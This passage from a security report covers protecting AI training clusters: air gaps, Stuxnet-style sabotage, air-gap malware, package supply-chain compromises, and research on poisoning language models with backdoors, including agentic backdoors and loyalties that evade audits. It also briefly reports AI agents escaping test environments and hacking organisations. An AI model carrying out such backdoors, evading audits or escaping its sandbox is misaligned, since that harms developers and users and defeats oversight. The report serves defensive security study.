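Developers' documents describe something closer to a filtered connection than an air gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) lists changes from a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Anthropic also says that its training and evaluation work has typically run in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) separate from its production systems.

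Blocking outbound traffic by default is a substantial improvement on the open connections of the research supercomputers described earlier. But "by default" leaves room for exceptions, and the rule's protection depends on how many there are and who approves them. An earlier Anthropic report on its ASL-3 safeguards mentions limits on outgoing bandwidth, control over the software on endpoints and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. Those measures were aimed at non-state attackers, so the SL5 threat model is not a fair standard for them.

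ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's interface, and verify the set-up before every evaluation. Repeated checks would also be useful for training clusters, because their isolation depends on cables and settings that people change.

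Practice elsewhere is less consistent. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres "sometimes" use physical air-gapping to keep training data clean and legally compliant, but they don't say how many do. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that developers must either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, because the common standards weren't written for such clusters. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Isolating the cluster does little to protect weights that leave the building on a laptop.

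The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to design and build a shielded data centre, so the first draft concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare. At least one developer has already accepted a shorter delay. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company postponed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

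## How have attackers entered networks that were cut off?

There appears to be no public account of an attack on an air-gapped training cluster. Most of what is known about how air gaps fail comes from attacks on an Iranian uranium plant, an embassy and a European government organisation. The attackers usually relied on someone carrying in a laptop or portable drive, often without knowing that it contained malware.

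### Stuxnet

The Natanz plant in Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. At the time of the attack, the plant had no direct connection to the internet. Pipes joined the centrifuges into groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the valves and motors, and engineers programmed the controllers from Windows computers, often laptops.

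Stuxnet was malware designed to damage centrifuges by taking over their controllers. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version that changed the gas pressure and a later one that changed the rotor speed. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) reports that the pressure version was in circulation by November 2007. That version spread only through project files, which hold the settings for controllers, and it infected a computer when someone opened an infected file in the manufacturer's software. Langner concludes that somebody had to install it directly on an engineer's machine or pass along a USB stick with an infected file.

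The 2009 version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, could copy itself across a local network and onto USB drives without needing the manufacturer's software. Langner suspects the attackers had by then lost direct access to the plant's staff, or had never had access to those who worked on this part of the equipment.

The attackers behind Stuxnet first infected likely suppliers of the plant they were targeting. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified four of the five as Iranian industrial automation companies. The fifth was probably Kala Electric, which made the centrifuges. One company's computer was infected about 12 hours after the attackers finished building that copy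 of Stuxnet, so Kaspersky thinks it almost certainly didn't arrive on a USB drive.

Removable drives probably helped Stuxnet reach isolated computers. In a scenario it labels as speculation, Symantec suggests that Stuxnet first spread through local networks and then crossed to the engineers' isolated computers on a removable drive. Langner thinks that contractors carried it into the plant on their own laptops and USB sticks, and that nobody at the gate challenged them.

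### Sabotage without live instructions

The attackers behind Stuxnet could send instructions to infected machines that had internet access, but they couldn't expect to reach the engineers' computers, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. Stuxnet checked whether a controller had the right configuration and attacked only if it did. Newer copies updated older ones over the local network.

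In August 2010, Iran's telecoms provider blocked the servers that the attackers had been using, but Stuxnet continued to operate without them. Langner points out that the attackers could not have called off the attack, because Stuxnet had no function for removing the harmful code from a controller.

The pressure version waited for a particular combination of conditions in the plant. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it shut valves and let the pressure rise. The plant's control program kept running, but its commands had no effect. It received the false readings, as did the control room screens and any automatic alarms.

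The speed version used a simpler trick, though people often credit it with this one too. It suspended the plant's control program for up to an hour, so any display would have kept showing the last speed stored in the controller's memory. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number looked right. Meanwhile, Stuxnet ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and may break. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

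It's hard to say how much damage Stuxnet did. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem affected at least 11 cascades, or about 1,800 centrifuges, in one part of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*. Not all of those centrifuges necessarily broke. Even without an attack, up to 10% of centrifuges of this type failed each year. With some 4,000 running, staff would have expected as many as 400 failures a year, or more than one a day.

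Langner argues that the attackers kept the damage low so that it would blend in with these failures and the engineers would blame themselves. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme by two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed it by about as long because Iran had 5,000 spares.

### Silent tampering with a training run

An intruder could try something similar on a training cluster. Staff monitor a run partly by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data and should fall over time. The nodes calculate the loss, so an intruder who controls them could alter the training and report a normal-looking figure. The cluster's ordinary faults would help hide the tampering, as the centrifuges' faults did. Meta (2025) explains that hardware sometimes miscalculates without leaving any trace, that such errors can go unnoticed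 for long periods, and that finding the device responsible takes a lot of engineering and telemetry.

The fast16 malware is a closer parallel than Stuxnet, although it spread over ordinary network shares rather than across an air gap. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates it to 2005 and describes how it altered scientific software as the computer read it from disk, so that the software gave slightly wrong answers. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that two of its targets were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. Repeating a calculation on a clean machine would have exposed the error, but fast16 was designed to spread through a whole site, so a second machine there would probably have given the same wrong answer.

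Sabotaging a training run differs from Stuxnet in several ways, most of which favour the defender. Staff cannot restore a broken rotor, but they can restart a training run from a clean checkpoint if they have kept one. They can also copy a checkpoint to a machine outside the intruder's control and test the model there. A model that has learned badly will do badly on the tests, whatever the nodes reported, but a model with a backdoor would probably pass them.

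Natanz also changed less often than a training environment does. The pressure attack depended on so many details that Langner thinks almost any change to the plant's set-up would have made it useless. Researchers change training code all the time, so malware that has to work without live instructions might fail for the same reason. But much training software is open source, so an attacker can practise on it without first stealing the code.

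Staff could also recalculate some training steps on clean machines. Repeating the whole illustrative run would double the computation, but repeating a random 1% of its 518,000 steps would add about 1%, plus the work of saving the weights before each repeated step. If an intruder had altered one step in 1,000, the sample would include at least one altered step more than 99% of the time. The check would be less useful against very small alterations, because rounding can make even two unaltered runs of the same step differ slightly.

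### Malware built to cross air gaps

Stuxnet is one of many pieces of malware designed for isolated networks. In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed 17 malware frameworks (sets of programs that work together) that attackers had built for this purpose over 15 years. All 17 used USB drives and targeted only Windows, SecurityWeek reported. Four had emerged in 2020. That could mean attackers were becoming more interested in isolated networks, but with numbers this small, it could also mean researchers were looking harder.

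ESET counted only frameworks that set up a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so it left out cases such as an employee copying files by hand. None of the 17 frameworks would run on a Linux training node, but a state that can write malware for centrifuge controllers can also write it for Linux, and the computers that staff use to prepare drives may well run Windows.

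ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes two espionage campaigns by the group GoldenJackal. By August 2019, the group was targeting isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. Between May 2022 and March 2024, it used a newer set of tools several times against a government organisation in an EU country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Advanced Threat Group GoldenJackal Exploits Air-Gapped Systems* lists the main tools used in the embassy attack. One moved malicious files on USB drives, another gave the attackers continuing access to a machine, and a third collected files and sent them out.

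The best-documented recent example is a set of tools from APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The attack begins when someone opens a disguised shortcut on an internet-connected computer. One tool then hides the files on any USB drive plugged into that computer and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place, so anyone who tries to open one of the files on another computer infects that computer.

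A second APT37 tool hides commands on the drive while it is plugged into the connected machine. On the isolated machine, the tool runs the commands addressed to that machine and saves the results to the drive, and the results get out the next time someone plugs the drive into a connected computer. Park explains in detail how the tools work but doesn't name any isolated network that they entered, so they are better evidence of what attackers are preparing than of a successful theft.

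### Which defences break which step

These espionage tools follow much the same sequence. The attackers compromise a connected machine, infect a drive, and wait for someone to carry it to the isolated network. Their program then runs there without live instructions, and the attackers wait for a drive to bring out the results. Stuxnet did not need that last step because its purpose was to cause damage.

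Waiting for staff to carry a drive in and out makes the attack much slower. If they do this once a week at the illustrative cluster, an attacker gets about eight exchanges in a 60-day run, whereas an AI agent with a live connection can issue 1,500 commands in an hour. The attacker therefore has to predict most of what the program will encounter inside, or send in software that can choose its next steps without instructions. An AI model might eventually do this, though none of these attacks is known to have used one.

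Common defences interrupt the sequence at different points:

| Defence | Infecting a drive outside | Getting the program in | Running it inside | Getting results out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media control: staff use only registered drives, scan them on the way in and wipe them before they leave | Harder, if the drives never touch ordinary office computers | Stops malware that the scanner recognises | No effect | Stops it, if the wiping machine is clean |
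| One-way link inwards, replacing drives | Removes the drive, but an infected sending machine can still add files | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Disabled USB ports | No effect | Stops it, except at the machine that loads approved files | No effect | Stops it, with the same exception |
| Allow-listed software: machines run only approved programs | No effect, unless the outside machines also have a list | No effect | Stops unapproved programs | Stops the tools that collect the results |

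Disabling ports is cheap and would have blocked the USB route on most machines. But every isolated network needs some way to load files, and the machine that loads them becomes the obvious target. The draft SL5 standard described earlier relies on encrypted drives to carry large files between weight enclaves. Encryption protects the files if somebody loses a drive, but it doesn't stop an infected machine from writing malware to the drive.

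Allow-listing is the only one of the four that stops a program after it has arrived, but how well it works depends on what the list allows. Some of Stuxnet's files were signed with certificates stolen from two hardware companies, so a list that allowed any validly signed program would have let them run. The APT37 tools work through a genuine copy of the interpreter for the Ruby programming language, so a list that allowed the interpreter would in effect have allowed any script given to it. This is a serious problem for training clusters, where nearly every node has to run Python. The list has to cover scripts as well as the interpreter, as the SL5 draft's rule on signing all code in an enclave would do.

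ESET adds that endpoint products can usually block several kinds of exploits that these frameworks use if the operator keeps the products up to date, which is harder behind an air gap.

### People with access

Someone who works inside a facility can carry malware past most of these defences. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how Stuxnet first entered Natanz. *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (NL Times, 2019) summarises the earlier one, in which the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer who visited the plant several times as a technician. According to that account, the engineer collected information that helped the Americans and Israelis adapt the malware, and brought the malware in on a USB stick around September 2007.

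Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper later named Dutch engineer Erik van Sabben as the person who released Stuxnet. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* repeats the allegation that he installed the malware on a water pump, but says it's unclear exactly how he did so or how much he knew.

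Both accounts rely heavily on intelligence sources. They differ on who carried the malware, but in both it was a recruited person with a legitimate reason to be there. This fits Langner's conclusion, reached years earlier from the code alone, that someone had to deliver the pressure version by hand.

Langner considers people who carry malware unknowingly a much bigger problem than the few who mean harm. At one supervised repair visit every other day, the illustrative training run would have about 30 visits in which someone could unknowingly bring in malware. A rule requiring two people in the room makes it harder for a visitor to plug in something unauthorised, but an escort can't tell by looking whether a supplier's diagnostic laptop is infected.

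### Forgotten connections

Some networks that are supposed to be air-gapped still have an outside connection that an attacker can use. A supplier may have kept a remote maintenance link, or someone may have left a temporary cable in place after moving equipment.

Stuxnet later spread widely, even though it copied itself only between machines on the same network or through shared files and drives. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. Langner attributes this to contractors who took infected laptops to other clients, some of which used virtual private networks (VPNs), which connect distant machines over the internet as if they were on the same local network. This evidence mostly concerns ordinary company networks, and there is much less public evidence of attackers entering air-gapped networks through forgotten links.

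An operator can look for links to outside networks by regularly trying to reach an outside address from every part of the isolated network. Any reply means that a link exists. The test would miss a link that accepts only incoming connections, or one that a supplier switches on twice a year, so someone also has to trace the cables.

### How much the known cases can prove

Nobody can tell from these cases how often air gaps keep attackers out. Researchers can report only the attacks they find, and an organisation whose air gap stopped an attack seldom announces it and may never know. Suppose that each of ESET's 17 frameworks got into one isolated network. The public record would be the same whether attackers had made 20 attempts in all or 2,000, but air gaps would have stopped 15% of attempts in the first case and more than 99% in the second.

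Successful attacks are missing from the record too. Someone submitted a sample of Stuxnet to VirusTotal in 2007, and no antivirus company understood it at the time. The main fast16 program had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade when SentinelOne wrote about it, and only one antivirus engine flagged it, with limited confidence.

The cases are better evidence of the resources needed to cross an air gap. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. Langner adds that the attackers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, which is beyond the reach of criminals. An OODA Loop headline gives a figure of a billion dollars, which would match the budget of RAND's SL5 attacker, but a headline is weak evidence.

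Langner expects later attacks to be cheaper because the techniques are now public and most targets use standard equipment. A training cluster, built from widely sold processors and open-source software, is more standard than the secret uranium plant was.

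## Does isolation stop poisoned data and tampered software?

An air gap keeps out attackers who need a network connection. But the illustrative cluster needs a billion documents and a lot of third-party software, which staff bring in through the approved channel, and an attacker can change one of those files before staff collect it. Malware on a USB drive also depends on staff to carry it in, but unlike the documents and libraries, it is not something anyone at the site intends to use.

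Isolation does little to keep out poisoned documents or tampered libraries, but it limits what tampered software can do once inside. It also brings everything through a single entry point, where staff can inspect it. So far, inspection has worked better for software than for data.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made it look impractical against large models, because 0.1% of a billion-document corpus is a million documents, and a larger corpus would require even more.

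Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens for the largest.

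Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained each version three times, for 72 models in all.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

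In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned documents also determined whether a model learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

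If this holds generally, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more clean data, and a bigger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, though, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as smuggling out data. The illustrative model has 77 times as many weights as the largest one tested. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, but further training on clean data did weaken their language-switching backdoor.

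### Behaviours that need more than 250 documents

Several results from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour an attacker wants to plant. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to give a 4-billion-weight agent a backdoor for hidden tool calls, in which the agent operates another program without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however small the clean dataset, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their percentage of the dataset, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

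Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which the model downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on a poisoned corpus of 100 billion tokens, then put each through clean versions of the usual later training stages to produce an agent that works by typing commands.

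The poison consisted of about 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the corpus. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was 10.5%. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4% in a single run.

Half a million documents is 2,000 times the 250 used in the 2025 experiment, so 250 is best read as a low figure for an easy behaviour. An attacker might still accept 1.4% if thousands of people use the agent every day. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the poisoning.

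An air gap would have stopped this behaviour from doing harm inside the isolated network, because the agent couldn't have reached the attacker's server. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files if an attacker had planted that behaviour instead.

Results differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found the opposite pattern after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

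Both results may be right. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference that could affect many ordinary answers, so clean fine-tuning had many chances to correct it. Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that the clean examples presumably never contained. If that explains the difference, later training is a reasonable defence against propaganda but a poor one against backdoors. Neither team tested a model close in size to the illustrative one.

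For some kinds of poison, the percentage of poisoned data does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used one model to write short, harmless-looking answers while secretly favouring a person, country or religion, then removed every answer that mentioned the favourite. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data, which a contractor could do but a stranger posting on the web probably couldn't.

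An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs to poison a sizeable share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's general loss of quality grows with the poisoned fraction of that data. Adding clean data therefore helps against this kind of attack.

### How planted documents reach a developer

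*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to poison datasets that many developers share. The first exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the content itself. When the registration of a listed site's domain name expires, anyone can buy the name and put up something else, and every developer who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new content. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for around $60.

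The other method exploits Wikipedia snapshots, which the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a regular schedule and developers use as training data. An attacker edits articles just before a snapshot, which preserves the changes even if volunteers undo them minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

But Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus, and developers discard most of what they collect. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on ordinary web pages to estimate how often one would survive processing. Of the roughly 182,000 pages they scanned, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall estimate of 0.13%.

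At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. That would be a large but not extraordinary spam campaign, and an attacker who chose sites well might need fewer pages. The estimate comes from one openly published set of filters, and a company's private filters could let through more or fewer pages.

Routine cleaning may work best against the kind of poison that worked with 250 documents. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims in their propaganda survived.

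### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose 250 of the billion documents in the illustrative corpus are poisoned. Staff choose one million at random, read them all, and recognise every poisoned document they see. The chance that the sample contains at least one is about 22%. If they read 10,000, the chance is about 0.25%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 12 million. At one minute per document, it would take 100 people one year to read that many.

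Sampling works much better against larger attacks. If the attacker needed 500,000 documents, a sample of 10,000 would contain about five, and the chance of missing them all would be less than 1%. Finding one is often enough, because staff can then search the rest of the corpus for anything similar. But they have to recognise it first, and Hu and colleagues had more success with documents that looked like ordinary technical writing than with obvious imitations of a conversation.

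An automatic filter can read the whole corpus, but an attacker can compensate by planting more. If the attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90%, 250 remain. The last column of the table uses the 0.13% survival rate from Graf and colleagues:

| Poisoned documents the filter removes | Documents that must reach the filter for 250 to remain | Web pages the attacker must try |
| --- | --- | --- |
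| None | 250 | 190,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 98.4% | 15,600 | 12 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 190 million |

Even imperfect filters are therefore useful, because with each improvement the attack takes more work and is easier to notice. Someone who posts on 12 million pages is much more likely to attract attention than someone who posts on 190,000.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports the 98.4% in the table as the measured average for a filter tested on 19 poisoned collections of multimodal data, such as images with captions. The filter also wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. A developer could discard everything the filter flagged, since losing 54 million documents out of a billion at that rate would probably do little harm.

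Having people read the flagged documents would be more informative. If the filter catches 246 of the 250 poisoned documents along with 54 million clean ones, a random sample of a million flagged documents has about a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned document, compared with 22% for a million unfiltered documents. A sample of 10,000 flagged documents has about a 4.5% chance, which is 18 times the chance for the same number of unfiltered documents.

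All of this depends on the filter working against the attack in question. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their poisoned fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped the attack. They tabulated catch rates for four filters, which found less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when an AI judge was given a full description of the attack. The same kinds of filter flagged clean data about as often, so they were no better than choosing documents at random.

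*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure. It tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples that read like ordinary answers on the topic. Most versions of these filters found none of the poison, and the best found 40% of it.

AI reviewers do better when poison makes up a large share of the data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a small Claude model read fine-tuning data in which 3.125% of the examples were poisoned. It gave three examples its highest concern rating, and one of them was poisoned, which is enough to start an investigation. Five methods of questioning the finished models detected the problem at most 3.3% of the time, so reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models. But 3.125% is 125,000 times the share that 250 poisoned documents make up in a billion.

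### Tampered packages

PyTorch is a widely used open-source library for training models. In December 2022, its nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The standard installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, so people who used it to install the Linux test build between 25 and 30 December got the fake package.

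PyTorch reported that the package, when loaded by a program, collected login keys, system settings that often include passwords, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it couldn't have taken a checkpoint, but a stolen login key might have let someone take one later. Wiz (2022), a security company, notes that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

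The stable release of PyTorch was unaffected. The project fixed the problem by renaming the dependency and registering a harmless placeholder under the new name on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack.

In a more recent attack, in March 2026, attackers obtained a token that let them publish new versions of a real package, LiteLLM, instead of a lookalike. LiteLLM gives programs a common way to use many different language models, and people install it 15 to 20 million times a week. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that another compromised piece of software, used in LiteLLM's development, had exposed the token.

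The malicious versions of LiteLLM stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. No one reported the problem for the first 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

The next month, attackers did the same to PyTorch Lightning, a framework that organises training runs. They published two malicious versions 13 minutes apart, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. A user who noticed something wrong with the first might well have taken the second for a fix. The malware stole developers' credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of other projects. Costa reports in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that neither version had a matching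 release in the project's public code repository. Staff who compared the package with the repository before installing would have noticed this.

### How an air gap changes the harm

An air-gapped cluster would probably have avoided the LiteLLM attack because it updates slowly. If staff download new packages once a week at a random time, they have only about a 1.5% chance of downloading during the attack's window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Even if they did, they would spend two days checking the package before transferring it to the cluster, and PyPI would have blocked it long before those checks ended. Their own copy would still be malicious, so they need to check the package index again just before the transfer.

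A connected cluster can get much the same benefit from a rule against installing newly released packages. PyPI recommends a waiting period, such as three days, along with lock files, which record the exact version and fingerprint of each package so that the installer rejects anything different. But some new versions fix flaws that attackers are already using, as happened with Ray. PyPI therefore suggests letting security updates skip the wait, though someone then has to decide which updates qualify.

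Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. These attackers stole credentials from thousands of strangers at once, and people noticed within hours. A state that wanted to alter one developer's training run would tamper with a package more discreetly. The fast16 malware went almost unrecognised for nearly a decade, so a delay of two days or even two months might make no difference.

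If one of these packages did get into the illustrative cluster, it could collect the same passwords and keys, but it couldn't immediately send them to the attacker because the cluster would have no outside connection. Its attempts to connect would stand out on an isolated network. If nobody was looking for them, the malware might keep trying for weeks without the attacker learning that it had arrived.

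Other kinds of harm don't need a network connection. Trend Micro, a security company, found that a bug in the LiteLLM malware made it start new processes in an endless loop, which crashed the machines it was on. The bug would have crashed an isolated training node too, and if all 1,000 nodes start from the same system image, it could have stopped the training run.

Tampered software could also change what the model learns. An altered library used in the training calculations could leave out certain examples, add small errors to the results, or teach the model a backdoor. The attacker would have to write this code in advance, as with Stuxnet. Endpoint detection would have little to detect, because the library would run inside the training program and might not start a new process or open an unusual file.

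Repeating a sample of the training steps on clean machines could catch a tampered library, but only if those machines have a clean copy. If staff installed the library on both sets of machines from the same download, the results would match. Building the clean copy independently, from source code that staff had reviewed, would allow a better comparison but take far more work.

### Model files that run code

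Some model file formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Python rebuilds a pickled object by following instructions in the file, which can make it run almost any code. PyTorch has long used pickle for its checkpoints, so opening one from an untrusted source can run malicious code.

Even a developer that trains its own models from scratch often needs models made by others. Staff may use a small open model to filter documents, or a larger one to write training examples. These models enter the isolated environment by the same route as the data and software packages.

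Safetensors, a safer format, holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it doesn't run code from the file. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has also blocked arbitrary code by default when it loads a checkpoint, though users sometimes turn this protection off to open an old file. Some models also come with separate Python code that the user has to run, in which case a safe format for the weights doesn't help much.

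Staff can reduce the risk by opening an outside model on a disposable machine with no access to anything valuable, converting it to a safe format, and bringing only the converted file into the isolated environment. This removes hidden code but not a backdoor in the model's behaviour, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

The cluster's own checkpoints need the same care. An intruder who can write to the storage but can't log in to the compute nodes could add instructions to a pickle checkpoint, and the nodes might run them at the next restart.

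### The official guidance

Official guidance tends to cover either the security of the data centre or the behaviour of the model. In their draft on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson recommend encryption, strict account controls, and monitoring of model inputs and outputs. Most of these measures protect a dataset from tampering after the developer has collected it. They would stop an intruder from editing the corpus in the storage zone, but encrypting a document does not help if it was already poisoned when it arrived.

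NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor. It suggests that dataset publishers also publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the files, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that it hasn't changed. Checking the hashes would defeat the attack that uses expired web addresses, but it wouldn't detect pages that were already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hashes.

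The draft SL5 standard goes further than either, because Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data like a hardware component that may arrive already compromised. All of it must first go into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic screening then checks for poisoned examples and inputs designed to manipulate a model. Anything that fails stays in quarantine, and the transfer equipment must make the screening impossible to skip.

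The rule covers everything a model might read, including test questions, prompts, configuration files, images, audio and code. Developers may set stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker may write code to deceive an AI system that reviews it. That is a good reason to keep the screening separate from the internal network, because a manipulated screener then has access to less.

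People review all or a sample of the material that automatic screening quarantines. At the 5.4% false-alarm rate mentioned above, reviewing all of it would require reading 54 million documents from the illustrative corpus, or about 450 years of work for one person at a minute per document. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be 100,000 documents, which ten people could read in a month.

The draft does not require anyone to read documents that pass the screening, so if the detector misses the 250 poisoned documents, they can enter the training environment unread. It would be sensible to have people read a random sample of the documents that pass, although the earlier calculation suggests they would find only the larger attacks.

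"Robust adversarial content detection remains an open research problem," Thiergart and colleagues write, and they consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft tells developers to invest in detection research and lists the feasibility of detection among the main open questions. This is a serious gap for SL5 because an attacker at that level can test poisoned documents against every published filter before planting them.

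Developers can make screening easier by choosing sources more carefully. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates to see what was added. An isolated site has to collect its data in batches anyway, so it could do this with little extra delay.

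Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, and have more confidence in checking what the finished agent does. A backdoored agent still has to issue the harmful command, so software can examine each command before it runs, block those that aren't on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm the risky ones. This works even if nobody finds the poisoned documents. It would be much less effective against a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, because there would be no single command to block.

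## Can stolen weights leave an isolated environment?

Stolen weights are useless to a thief until they leave the isolated environment, and their size makes the transfer slow. The transfer time is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave.

The illustrative 2-terabyte checkpoint contains 16 trillion bits (2 × 10¹² bytes × 8). A connection that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, a second would move it in 16,000 seconds, which is about 4.4 hours. The table adds two slower rates and two smaller things worth stealing:

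| Rate | 2-terabyte checkpoint | Ten-page description of a training method (30 kilobytes) | 256-bit encryption key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | Under a millisecond | Under a microsecond |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | A quarter of a second | Under a millisecond |
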